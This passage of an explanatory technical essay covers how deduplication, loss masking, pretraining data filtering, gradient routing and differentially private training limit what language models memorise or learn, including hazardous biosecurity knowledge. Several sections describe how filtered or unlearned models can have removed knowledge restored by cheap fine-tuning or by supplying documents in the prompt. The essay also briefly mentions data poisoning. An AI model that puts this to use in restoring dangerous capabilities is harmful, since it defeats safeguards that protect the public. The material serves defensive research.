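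In Lee and colleagues' experiments, models trained on deduplicated data still copied more from passages that had been common in the original data than from unique ones. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) suggests this happens because any deduplication method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text is imperfect, and because a text can be a duplicate under one reasonable definition but not under another.

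### What a near-copy is worth

The effect of the missed near-copies depends on how much an altered copy helps a model memorize the original. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured this in *The mosaic memory of large language models* using 100-token canaries. They generated 200 canaries with a language model and flipped a coin for each. For each heads, they inserted the canary and nine altered versions of it into a public-domain book. They then trained existing models for one pass on 100 such books and ran a membership test on the original canaries.

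To put a value on the altered versions, they repeated the training with between one and ten exact copies, and found the number of exact copies that made the canary equally easy to detect. If n texts (the original and its variants) have the same effect as ν exact copies, each variant is worth

ρ = (ν − 1) / (n − 1)

of an exact copy. In one run with ten changed tokens per variant, the ten texts had the effect of 6.36 exact copies, so ρ was 5.36/9, or about 0.60. The averages over five runs for GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion weights, were as follows.

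| Tokens changed, out of 100 | Value of one near-copy, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.19 |
| 75 | 0.08 |

The paper's headline figure, up to 0.8 of an exact copy, corresponds to about five changed tokens. Three other models of one to three billion weights behaved similarly, and all four models gave values between 0.60 and 0.65 with ten changed tokens. Inserting a random token after every 20 had little effect, leaving a value of 0.83. Changing the word order had more effect, and the value fell to about 0.53 when shuffling reversed the order of a tenth of all pairs of tokens.

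The 50-token rule misses two 100-token passages that differ only at the 34th and 67th tokens, because they share no run longer than 33 tokens. Yet judging by the table, the second passage probably counts for at least 0.8 of an exact copy in its effect on memorization.

Shilov and colleagues looked for passages repeated with changes in SlimPajama, a training dataset of 627 billion tokens. Its creators had already removed near-identical documents, which made up about half of the source data. Shilov and colleagues chose 100 passages that each still occurred about 1,000 times, searched 5% of the dataset for variants, and scaled up the counts to estimate totals for the full dataset. They estimated that each passage had, on average, about 4,000 variants within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50 edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.

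They then calculated that about 2,500 variants per passage within 20 edits would survive the 50-token rule, and about 6,000 within 30. Each of these variants still contributes more than 0.3 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. Even a stricter 20-token rule would leave thousands of variants at larger distances.

These figures describe heavily repeated text, such as software licences and the templated Wikipedia articles on French communes. Over 700,000 passages in SlimPajama occur at least 1,000 times. A rare fact such as the Harrowmere temperature would have far fewer near-copies, but a popular safety leaflet or a much-copied recipe might well have thousands. A developer who counted only exact matches would greatly underestimate the influence of such a text.

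### Corpus size, timing and model size

Deduplication reduces the number of copies of a text, but the same number of copies can have very different effects in different training runs. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied this with open models trained from scratch. The main models have one or eight billion weights and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. For each combination, the researchers trained one ordinary model and one with book passages, invented biographies, chat logs and exam questions added to its data.

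Each text was randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and pages that already contained the longer texts were removed. Any difference between texts with different counts is therefore due to the number of copies, not to some texts being easier to memorize. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and did not affect the models' general abilities.

On nearly every test, the eight-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens needed more copies of a text to memorize it than the one trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive text in a larger corpus. Dilution works for a secret whose number of copies stays fixed, such as a password on a single page. It probably helps much less with widespread knowledge, because a web crawl five times as large is likely to contain many more handbooks.

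Larger models memorized text after seeing fewer copies of it. A simple membership test, based on how well the model predicts the text, gave these scores on the invented biographies for the two models trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies in training data | One billion weights | Eight billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
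| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Text that appears 16 times in the training data is therefore moderately safe in the smaller model and almost fully exposed in the larger one. A developer cannot use experiments on a small model to choose a safe number of copies for a large one.

Memorization also depended on when the extra texts appeared. Wei and colleagues trained six more models, each with one billion weights, and included the extra texts in only one part of each training run. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model showed no sign of having memorized them. In versions saved during training, memorization rose while the texts appeared and faded after they stopped. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they were spread across the whole run.

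A developer who knows which documents are sensitive could leave them out, so placing text early in training makes more sense for whole sources, such as unsorted web text that might contain secrets nobody has found. Memorization of the early texts also faded only because nothing repeated them later. A fact that also appears in thousands of other documents would keep coming up throughout training.

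### Paraphrases: copying a text and knowing a fact

The mosaic-memory and Hubble experiments seem to disagree about paraphrases. Shilov and colleagues used three language models to paraphrase their canaries, and found that each paraphrase contributed only as much to memorization as 0.13 to 0.34 of an exact copy. Paraphrases that kept more of the original word sequences contributed more. Replacing 15 of the 100 tokens with random ones badly garbles the meaning, but each of these garbled copies contributed as much as 0.43 of an exact copy, more than any paraphrase. The researchers conclude that this kind of memorization depends mainly on shared wording and only slightly on shared meaning. They add that larger models trained from scratch might behave differently.

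Wei and colleagues trained two models on paraphrased biographies. For example, a biography would appear in 64 different wordings instead of 64 identical copies, and a program checked that each wording kept every personal detail. The models still learned the details. Someone who knew only a person's name could use the larger model to pick out that person's other details more accurately if it had been trained on many paraphrases than if it had been trained on the same number of exact copies.

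Shilov and colleagues measure how strongly a model has stored one particular string of words, which is close to verbatim memorization. Wei and colleagues instead measure factual knowledge, by asking for a birthplace or a university in words that the training text may not have used. Ten paraphrases of a sentence about where someone was born spread their effect over ten wordings, so the model stores no single wording very strongly. But all ten link the same name to the same birthplace, and each one strengthens that link.

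Results within the Hubble models support this explanation. When the question included the whole original biography except for one detail, the larger model chose the missing detail 100% of the time after training on exact copies, and 89% of the time after training on paraphrases. Repeating one text helps most when the question resembles that text. The biographies also contained a random identification code. Models trained on exact copies could produce the code when given everything that came before it in the biography, but not when given only the person's name.

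Suppose ten websites copy the potter's notebook. A model trained on them may complete "The Harrowmere pottery fires its blue glaze at" with the right temperature, yet fail when someone asks how hot the kiln gets for blue ware. If ten potters instead describe the firing in their own words, a model trained on their descriptions may answer that question correctly without reproducing any of their sentences.

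Paraphrases had an advantage only in the larger model, at high counts, when the test offered a list of candidate answers. The smaller model could not produce the paraphrased details in its own output. Paraphrased exam questions gave no benefit, since both models then scored no better than chance on the original questions.

Deduplication removes repeated wording, so it mainly reduces verbatim memorization. It leaves documents that explain the same thing in different words, and a model may learn more from those. This matters a great deal for hazardous knowledge, because a model can retain the knowledge without copying the text. A developer who checks for copied passages after deduplication could see a twentyfold reduction while the model's knowledge of glazes has barely changed.

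### Skipping tokens during training

Another approach leaves the data alone and changes what the model learns from it. In ordinary training, the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) covers every token of a passage. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) proposes leaving some tokens out of it:

loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ × log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

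Here P is the probability that the model gives to token xᵢ after the tokens before it. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts toward the loss and 0 if it is skipped, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. The model still receives the skipped tokens as context for later ones, but it is not trained to predict them. When it later generates text from the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess usually makes the rest of the text diverge from the original.

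Training must skip the same tokens in every copy of a passage. If it skipped different tokens each time, the model would eventually learn all of them. To ensure this consistency, the method applies a fixed rule to the few tokens before each token to determine whether to skip it.

The effect grows with the length of the passage. Suppose a model has memorized a passage and gives each token it was trained on a probability of 0.999, but only 0.95 to skipped tokens, which it has to infer from context. In the paper's example, which uses these figures, skipping every third token in training lowers the chance of reciting 16 tokens correctly from 98.41% to 75.26%. By the same calculation, the chance for 256 tokens falls from 77% to about 1%.

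Later tests on larger models confirm that the method prevents recitation. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports on models with one, three and eight billion weights, trained up to 128 times on the same passages from books. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, the largest model trained with the ordinary loss reproduced most of the next 500 almost perfectly, with similarity scores above 0.95 out of 1. With the modified loss, which skipped only 2% of tokens, scores stayed below 0.4 at every size. Performance on standard benchmarks was about the same or better.

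*Democratizing AI* (2025) tested the loss on much larger models, with 70 and 405 billion weights, and skipped half the tokens. Exact recitation fell to about the same level as for text outside the experiment's training data. It rose slightly in the larger model, probably because that model had already learned the skipped tokens from Wikipedia during its original training.

That exception points to the method's main weakness. The skipping rule depends on the preceding tokens (13 of them in *Democratizing AI*), so changing a word shortly before a gap can move the gap in a near-copy. The model can then learn from one version what training skipped in the other. Facts are also much shorter than passages. The Harrowmere temperature is only a few tokens long, and if training skips 2% of tokens, it will usually skip none of those. Even if it skips one in the notebook, it will probably include the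 same token in the letter or the forum posts, where different words come before it. These tests measured recitation, so they are not evidence that the method limits factual knowledge.

### What deduplication adds to a privacy guarantee

Kandpal and colleagues argue that deduplication remains necessary even with differential privacy, because exact and near copies can together have a large effect on a model even when the effect of each copy is strongly limited. Deduplication lowers k, the number of supporting records in the group calculation, and the limit on their combined effect tightens steeply with each copy removed.

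The relevant number is how many copies are in the final training data, because repeated sampling of a document, which VaultGemma's developers allowed, puts copies back after deduplication. A near-copy also counts as a whole record, even if its measured effect is only a fifth of an exact copy's, because ρ is an average over a few experiments and a guarantee has to hold in the worst case.

Deduplication can also change what the guarantee covers. Suppose pages A and C are too different to count as duplicates, but page B is similar to both. The program keeps both A and C if B is absent, but if B is present it links all three into one cluster and keeps only one page. Adding a single page to the raw data can therefore change more than one record in the training data, so the published epsilon applies to the deduplicated data but not to the raw data. That is enough for a developer who counts the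 supporting records left after deduplication and wants to limit their influence, but it is a weaker guarantee for a person who wants to hide whether their page was ever in the raw collection.

Without private training, deduplication doesn't limit what a model can learn from a record, because it leaves at least one copy and ordinary training places no restriction on what the model learns from that copy. In the early experiments with planted secrets, a small network memorized a number that had been inserted only once. Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens scored higher on questions from three standard tests when their training data had included a single copy of each question with its answer.

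## Keeping out knowledge that appears in thousands of documents

Deduplication leaves behind the thousands of handbooks that explain the Harrowmere glaze in different words. A stricter privacy setting could limit what a model learns from them, but it would limit other knowledge too. For 10,000 records to have a joint epsilon of 2, group privacy requires an epsilon of 0.0002 for each record. A model trained under that limit could learn very little about the glaze or anything else that 10,000 or fewer records describe, because DP applies the same limit to every subject.

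To keep one well-known subject out of a model and keep the rest, someone has to name the subject and remove the documents about it before training. Removing them also takes out much of the material from which the model could infer a fact that no remaining document states, but it makes the model less useful to honest potters.

### A word list, then a classifier

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes such a filter in detail and tests it on language models with 6.9 billion weights. The filter was meant to keep out the knowledge covered by the biosecurity questions in WMDP, the proxy benchmark.

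The researchers began with 15,231 research papers that the WMDP team had collected as examples of this knowledge. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, to extract technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text, and then to check whether each term was relevant on its own. They dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, leaving 6,178.

A program then searches every document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two go straight into the training data. This plain text search takes almost no compute and clears more than 90% of documents. In the main dataset of about 410 million web documents, roughly 35 million (8.42%) contained two or more terms.

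Those documents go to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It splits each long document into chunks and rejects the document if any chunk scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers chose this very low threshold because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. With a threshold of 0.5, the same pipeline would have removed only 0.94% of the main dataset.

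Nearly all the labelled examples were research papers, but the same knowledge on the web might appear in a lecture, a news article or an exam. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite the papers in those three forms, and added web pages that another model had labelled.

Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of deduplicated web text, followed by 50 billion tokens with a larger share of science and question-answering. The researchers compared two main filters. The strong filter used only the word list and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter did the same in the first phase but added the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96%. Applying both the word list and the classifier to all the data would have taken 0.83% as much computation as training the model, including building the list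 and the labelled examples.

On a test set that included web pages, the word list caught about 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The classifier receives only the flagged documents, so it can clear harmless ones flagged by mistake but cannot catch relevant ones that the list missed.

### What the filtered models still knew

The filters reduced WMDP scores substantially and left general ability almost unchanged.

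| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The same, without questions that models can answer by guesswork | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| The same subject, without showing the options together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

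The first row overstates what the filtered models know. Always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues gave three other language models only the options, without the questions, and all three answered the same 405 questions correctly. The second row excludes those questions. For the third row, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, so that it could not compare the options and eliminate the odd ones. On this test the filtered models scored about 25%, the same as guessing.

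These models were modest, and the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered version passed 50% on WMDP. A more capable model might infer more from the remaining text.

A similar experiment at Anthropic had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their model's WMDP accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. This cut the model's margin over guessing by a third, with no significant loss on general tests. But the unfiltered model scored less than nine percentage points above guessing, so the experiment had little room to show an effect.

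A filter's accuracy on a test set is an unreliable guide to what a model will learn from the filtered data. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on artificial documents, and the best was a large model that followed written instructions about what to flag. But when they used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the trained model's WMDP score was slightly higher than with no filter at all. The smaller classifier alone worked better. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents.

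### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further on a subject that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of text from the WMDP papers. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as the added safeguards the team tested.

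Further training on harmless Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' WMDP scores either. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on a chosen subject. This suggests that circuit breaking hides knowledge the model still has, whereas filtering keeps the model from acquiring it.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a run of ten thousand steps costs about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good text to train on, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

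This obstacle is probably weakest for widely repeated knowledge. If thousands of public handbooks explain the glaze, a potter who wants to restore the subject can collect some of them. Filtering makes a subject harder to restore when good documents about it are rare or hard to identify, which is also when DP and deduplication already help most.

An even easier method is to put the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models performed well when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering had removed facts about the subject but not the general ability to read a passage and answer questions about it. Similarly, a model trained on no text about Harrowmere can still explain the potter's notebook to someone who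 pastes it into the prompt.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and a supplied passage together. This failure matters less if the model only repeats what the user has already found, as O'Brien and colleagues note about search tools. It is more serious if the user needs the model to interpret the document.

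### Filtering single tokens

When one paragraph of a document is dangerous, a filter that works on whole documents must either discard the rest or let the paragraph through. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, which learned some basic French from short quotations in a few of the English web pages it was trained on.

Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In one version, the model still receives the medical tokens as context but does not learn to predict them. This resembles the method for preventing recitation that skips tokens by a fixed rule, except that a classifier chooses which tokens to skip. In the other version, a blank marker also replaces each medical token, so the model never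 processes it.

Labelling tokens by hand would take too long, so the researchers used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. They identified 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two. They then extended each label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, to capture whole phrases. Finally, they trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and ran it on the full dataset.

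They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, then estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model with blanked-out tokens, it would need about one seven-thousandth of the computation used to train the filtered model. With document filtering, it would need about one thirtieth. The same pattern appeared on two medical exams, where the models with filtered tokens scored close to chance. Those models did slightly worse on biology, with no noticeable loss on other subjects.

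Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect in larger models. A likely reason is that a small model uses most of its capacity for general features of language, which it can learn from any text. A larger model also learns the details of particular subjects, which the filter withholds. The trend may not continue indefinitely. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

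Their retraining tests were less favourable to document filtering than those in *Deep Ignorance*. In a model with 1.8 billion weights, restoring medical knowledge took only 1.5 times as much text after document filtering as after RMU, the unlearning method introduced alongside WMDP. After token removal, it took 13 times as much as after RMU. The two studies differ in model size, subject and baseline, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that document filtering isn't always much harder to reverse than unlearning.

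To test whether a model without medical knowledge is also harder to control, the researchers trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained with documents filtered out learned the distinction poorly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

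When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. In a large enough model, lowering the threshold to remove more text can compensate for a poor classifier, but it also makes the model worse at everything else.

### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn to fill in missing ones, much as a text model predicts words. Biologists use them to estimate how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release the weights, and some already leave viral data out of training as a precaution.

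The researchers trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at filling in viral proteins at every size and had almost no effect on other proteins. The gap on viral proteins again widened with scale. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered model's score for predicting mutations in viral proteins (a correlation with laboratory measurements) rose by 0.196, while the filtered model's rose by only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, the gains were 0.232 and 0.231.

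Further training on the excluded proteins easily restored the missing knowledge. For the filtered model with 3 billion weights, matching the unfiltered model at filling in viral sequences cost $47 to $79. The filtered models with up to 35 million weights caught up before the researchers' first measurement. Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding the data because most of the relevant sequences are public.

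Larger models needed more training effort to recover. They learned faster from the restored data, but not by enough to make up for how much further behind filtering had left them. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, by contrast, larger models needed a smaller share of their original training effort to recover, so it is unclear whether filtering becomes harder to undo at the size of leading models. The protein results come from one training run for each combination of model size and filter, and most of the loss on viral proteins came from a single family of viruses.

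The study also shows that a narrow filter can work in this setting. When the researchers excluded only some viral families, performance fell mainly on those families and hardly at all on the others, so the models seem to have learned each family mostly from its own data. A narrow filter would probably work less well on text, because people constantly explain one subject by comparing it with another.

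### Confining a subject to removable weights

If a filter misses a document, ordinary training can spread that document's effect over the whole network. Developers can instead keep all the documents, direct what the model learns about a subject into a small set of weights, and delete those weights after training. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the general technique. Each training step calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight. Gradient routing multiplies parts of this calculation by zero so that each text changes only the region of the network chosen for its subject.

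Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that sorts training text into three groups:

- Text that a classifier confidently assigns to the unwanted subject changes only the reserved weights.
- Text that it confidently assigns to other subjects passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
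- Uncertain text trains the whole network in the ordinary way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The researchers tested this on a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. With ordinary filtering, the model's Spanish improved quickly once the filter missed even a few texts. With reserved weights and 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the finished model was almost as bad at Spanish as one trained with a perfect filter. Its English was slightly worse, at about the level of a model with a 99% filter after 80% of its training.

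The method tolerates missed texts because the reserved weights specialize early in training. Training on unlabelled Spanish then changes mainly those weights, even though it isn't restricted to them. In one run, the classifier missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the amount missed. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

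A more realistic test used English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject and a model with 254 million weights. Reserved weights removed more biology than filtering did at any given level of general ability, but required 5% to 6% more computation. Retraining restored the biology in 350 steps, about as many as after filtering (325 to 350), compared with 50 after RMU. Shilov and colleagues expect the method to fail, as filtering does, when the information is in the prompt.

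*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives each of four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language) its own small module inside one model. A developer can switch any combination of modules on or off, for instance to offer virology only to approved laboratories. Filtering the training data would require a separate training run for each combination. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, switching off modules gave nearly the same results as filtering.

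They also tested what happens when half the training data has no labels. A score of 0.85 on an unwanted subject means the model predicts text about it as well as an ordinary model, trained on all the data, did after 85% of its training. The model trained on filtered data scored 0.85, because it learned most of what filtering was supposed to withhold from the unlabelled half. The modular model scored 0.60.

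These results make removable weights attractive for a subject that is hard to label. But the evidence comes from small models, and almost all of it measures how well they predict text rather than what they can do. Roland and colleagues used only about half a million tokens in their retraining test, so it is weak evidence about what a determined user could achieve by retraining. They also acknowledge that no method may be able to separate two abilities that overlap heavily, such as firing a blue glaze and firing a green one. A developer who releases the weights would have to delete the modules first, since anyone could otherwise switch them back on.

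### Counting the documents a filter misses

Suppose 10,000 documents state the Harrowmere temperature. A filter that catches 99% of them leaves 100, and one that catches 99.99% leaves one. The table gives the resulting limits for a model trained with VaultGemma's epsilon of 2. These limits hold if one run in 1,000 would get the temperature right without any of the documents, and if each remaining document puts the temperature into only one 1,024-token sequence.

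| Share of documents caught | Documents left | Highest chance that the model states the fact |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 200 | no limit |
| 99% | 100 | no limit |
| 99.9% | 10 | no limit |
| 99.97% | 3 | 40% |
| 99.99% | 1 | 0.74% |

With 100 documents left, the formula multiplies the starting chance by e²⁰⁰, a number with 87 digits. Analysing the training method directly would give a lower figure, but probably still one too high to be useful. A guarantee for single records is therefore informative only when the filter is almost perfect. The word list in *Deep Ignorance*, which catches about 98% of the relevant documents, would leave about 200.

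Two filters are likely to miss the same documents, such as a transcript full of spelling errors or a forum post in potters' slang. Together they would therefore miss more than the one document in 10,000 expected if each caught 99% and their mistakes were independent. The second filter also has to search the documents that the first one passed, unlike the classifier in *Deep Ignorance*, which only reviews those that the word list has flagged.

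A developer would also struggle to show that a filter is this good. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one relevant document in 10,000, they would need to test it on about 30,000 relevant documents without a miss. The test set in *Deep Ignorance* had 10,809. Even a perfect result would apply only to documents like those in the test, and a low average miss rate across the whole subject could hide many misses for one fact.

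Filters can still work well without a bound. The models in *Deep Ignorance* scored no better than guessing on the hardest version of WMDP, although the word list had probably missed many relevant documents. But the number of documents a model needs to learn a subject may not grow with the size of its training data. Shilov and colleagues cite work on data poisoning (planting harmful text in a training set), where roughly the same number of documents was enough to influence models of different sizes. If the same holds for ordinary knowledge, a larger dataset needs a more accurate filter, because the same miss rate leaves more documents behind. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training that pushes a model away from medical text, but its experiments do not vary the quality of the classifier, so they do not show the effect of missed documents.

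Developers already combine some of these methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed near-duplicates and filtered out sexual content and personal data, but left filters for individual harms for later. O'Brien and colleagues also applied their filter to deduplicated web text. None of these filtering experiments used differential privacy.

We can therefore only infer from separate results how well filtering, deduplication and DP would work together. Filtering and deduplication could leave few enough documents containing the knowledge for the privacy bound to be useful. Filtering out the surrounding subject should also lower the starting chance, which DP does not change.

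## Training with differential privacy and what it costs

Some unwanted documents will survive any deduplication and filtering. Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from each of them by changing how training adjusts the weights. The standard method is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. It needs far more data and computation than ordinary training to reach the same quality, and it makes rare facts harder to learn, whether dangerous or harmless.

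### One step of DP-SGD

In each step of ordinary training, software takes a batch of examples and calculates their average gradient. It then moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction, which makes the text in the batch slightly more probable. DP-SGD, as McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, adds clipping and noise:

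1. Choose a random batch of about B examples.
2. Calculate a separate gradient g for each example.
3. Clip each gradient by dividing it by max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length and C is the clipping limit. A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C, and a shorter one stays the same.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add a random number to each weight's total, using a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ × C. Researchers call σ the noise multiplier.
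6. Divide by B and update the weights.

Suppose a model has two weights, the clipping limit is 1, and a batch contains the notebook with the Harrowmere temperature and two ordinary sentences about pottery.

| Example | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ordinary sentence | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) |
| Second ordinary sentence | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Potter's notebook | (−3, 4) | 5 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
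| Sum | (−1.6, 3.4) | 3.8 | (0.8, 0.2) |

Without clipping, the notebook has a larger effect than the two ordinary sentences combined and reverses the direction in which the first weight moves. Clipping reduces the notebook's effect to a fifth of its original size, so the ordinary sentences determine that weight's direction.

With a noise multiplier of 0.614, the two random numbers might be −0.5 and 0.7. The noisy sum is then (0.3, 0.9), and dividing by three gives (0.1, 0.3). The learning rate sets the size of the move. If it is 0.1, weights of 2 and 1 become 1.99 and 0.97.

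Without the notebook, the clipped sum would have been (1.4, −0.6), which is 1 away from the sum with it. No document can shift the sum by more than the clipping limit, however unusual it is. The noise only partly hides a shift of that size. Someone who knew the other two gradients and saw the noisy sum could correctly guess whether the notebook was in the batch about 79% of the time. A single step at this noise level therefore gives weak protection to a record known to be a candidate for the batch.

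### How privacy loss adds up

Most of the protection comes from random sampling. Suppose that one step, for a record certain to be in the batch, has an epsilon of 3 and a delta of zero. If the record has only a probability q of being in the batch, then with probability 1 − q the step is the same as if the record did not exist. An outcome with probability p without the record has a probability of at most

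(1 − q) × p + q × e³ × p = p × (1 + q × (e³ − 1))

with it. For VaultGemma, q was probably about 1 in 25,000. At that rate the factor is 1.00076, so sampling lowers the step's epsilon from 3 to about 0.00076. This only works if nobody outside knows which examples were in which batch.

Over many steps, the total epsilon grows more slowly than the number of steps, as *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* (2025) notes. The noise makes some steps look as if the record was present and others as if it was absent, and these partly cancel. Adding the epsilons ignores this cancellation and assumes that every step reveals as much as possible in the same direction. For 100,000 steps, it gives a total of 76, which is far too high to be useful. When the epsilon per step is this small, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. The advanced composition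 theorem gives a total of about 1.7 for this example, at a delta of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The reduction in noise is large. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal give the standard formula for bell-curve noise. By that formula, publishing the sum of everyone's clipped gradients once, at an epsilon of about 1 and the same delta, would take noise of nearly seven times the clipping limit. VaultGemma's developers reached an epsilon of 2 over 100,000 steps with noise of 0.614 times the limit.

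Developers choose epsilon, delta, the batch size and the number of steps, and a program called a privacy accountant finds the smallest noise multiplier that keeps the total privacy loss within the limit set by epsilon and delta. VaultGemma's developers used an accountant that tracks the whole probability distribution of the privacy loss, which gives a tighter bound than combining one epsilon per step.

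The epsilon that a privacy accountant calculates is valid only if training samples the data the way the calculation assumes. In Poisson sampling, each example enters each batch independently with a fixed probability, so batches vary in size, which is awkward for hardware built to process fixed amounts. According to the *VaultGemma* announcement, the developers first loaded data in uniform batches, then switched to Poisson sampling because it gave the best guarantee for the least noise. They padded batches that were too small and trimmed those that were too large. A developer who shuffles the data instead, but calculates epsilon as if for Poisson sampling, may publish a figure that is too low.

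### Batch size, model size and the other settings

McKenna and colleagues studied how to choose the settings for differentially private training. They trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights and tried 18 noise levels. BERT models learn to fill in missing words. The researchers then fitted a function that predicts the loss from the model size, number of steps and noise. They used this function with a privacy accountant to find the best way to use a given amount of computation for a given epsilon and number of records. Each record is a 512-token sequence, and each person contributes one.

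The function measures noise by the noise-batch ratio, which is the noise left in the average gradient after dividing by the batch size. Private training needs very large batches because the amount of noise added at each step does not depend on the batch size, so a larger batch leaves less noise in the average. The noise in each weight's gradient is small, but it adds up across a model with a billion weights. With a noise multiplier of 0.614 and a batch of 1,024, the combined noise is about 19 times as long as the longest possible average gradient. With a batch of 518,000, it is about 0.04 times as long.

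Batch size seems to be the most important setting in these experiments. The best value was often between 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and higher when there was more data. Larger batches eventually bring diminishing returns because they include each record more often, so the accountant requires more noise. Batch size also affects privacy in a way that epsilon and delta may not reflect. At an epsilon of 8 and a delta of 10⁻⁸, McKenna and colleagues found batch sizes with almost the same predicted loss but very different vulnerability to membership inference.

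Raising the clipping limit preserves more of each gradient but increases the noise in proportion, so the choice of limit matters less than one might expect. McKenna and colleagues set it at 1 throughout, low enough to clip most gradients, and adjusted the learning rate instead. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, rescale every gradient to the same length, so there is no limit to tune.

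Training for more steps gives the model more chances to learn, but each step then needs more noise to keep the same epsilon. About 10,000 steps typically worked best, though the largest datasets needed around 100,000.

Private models should also be much smaller. For 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. Common advice for ordinary training is 20 tokens of text per weight, but McKenna and colleagues recommend between 1,000 and 100,000 for private training with an epsilon between 1 and 10. Wang and colleagues note that as the layers of a network widen, the noise in each layer grows with the square root of the width, while the clipped gradient stays the same size. Developers usually find a good learning rate on a small model and transfer it to a large one by a standard rule, but this rule fails in private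 training unless they also keep the ratio of noise to gradient constant.

The table gives some of McKenna and colleagues' predictions for the point at which further computation stops helping much.

| Records | Epsilon | Weights | Steps | Batch size | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
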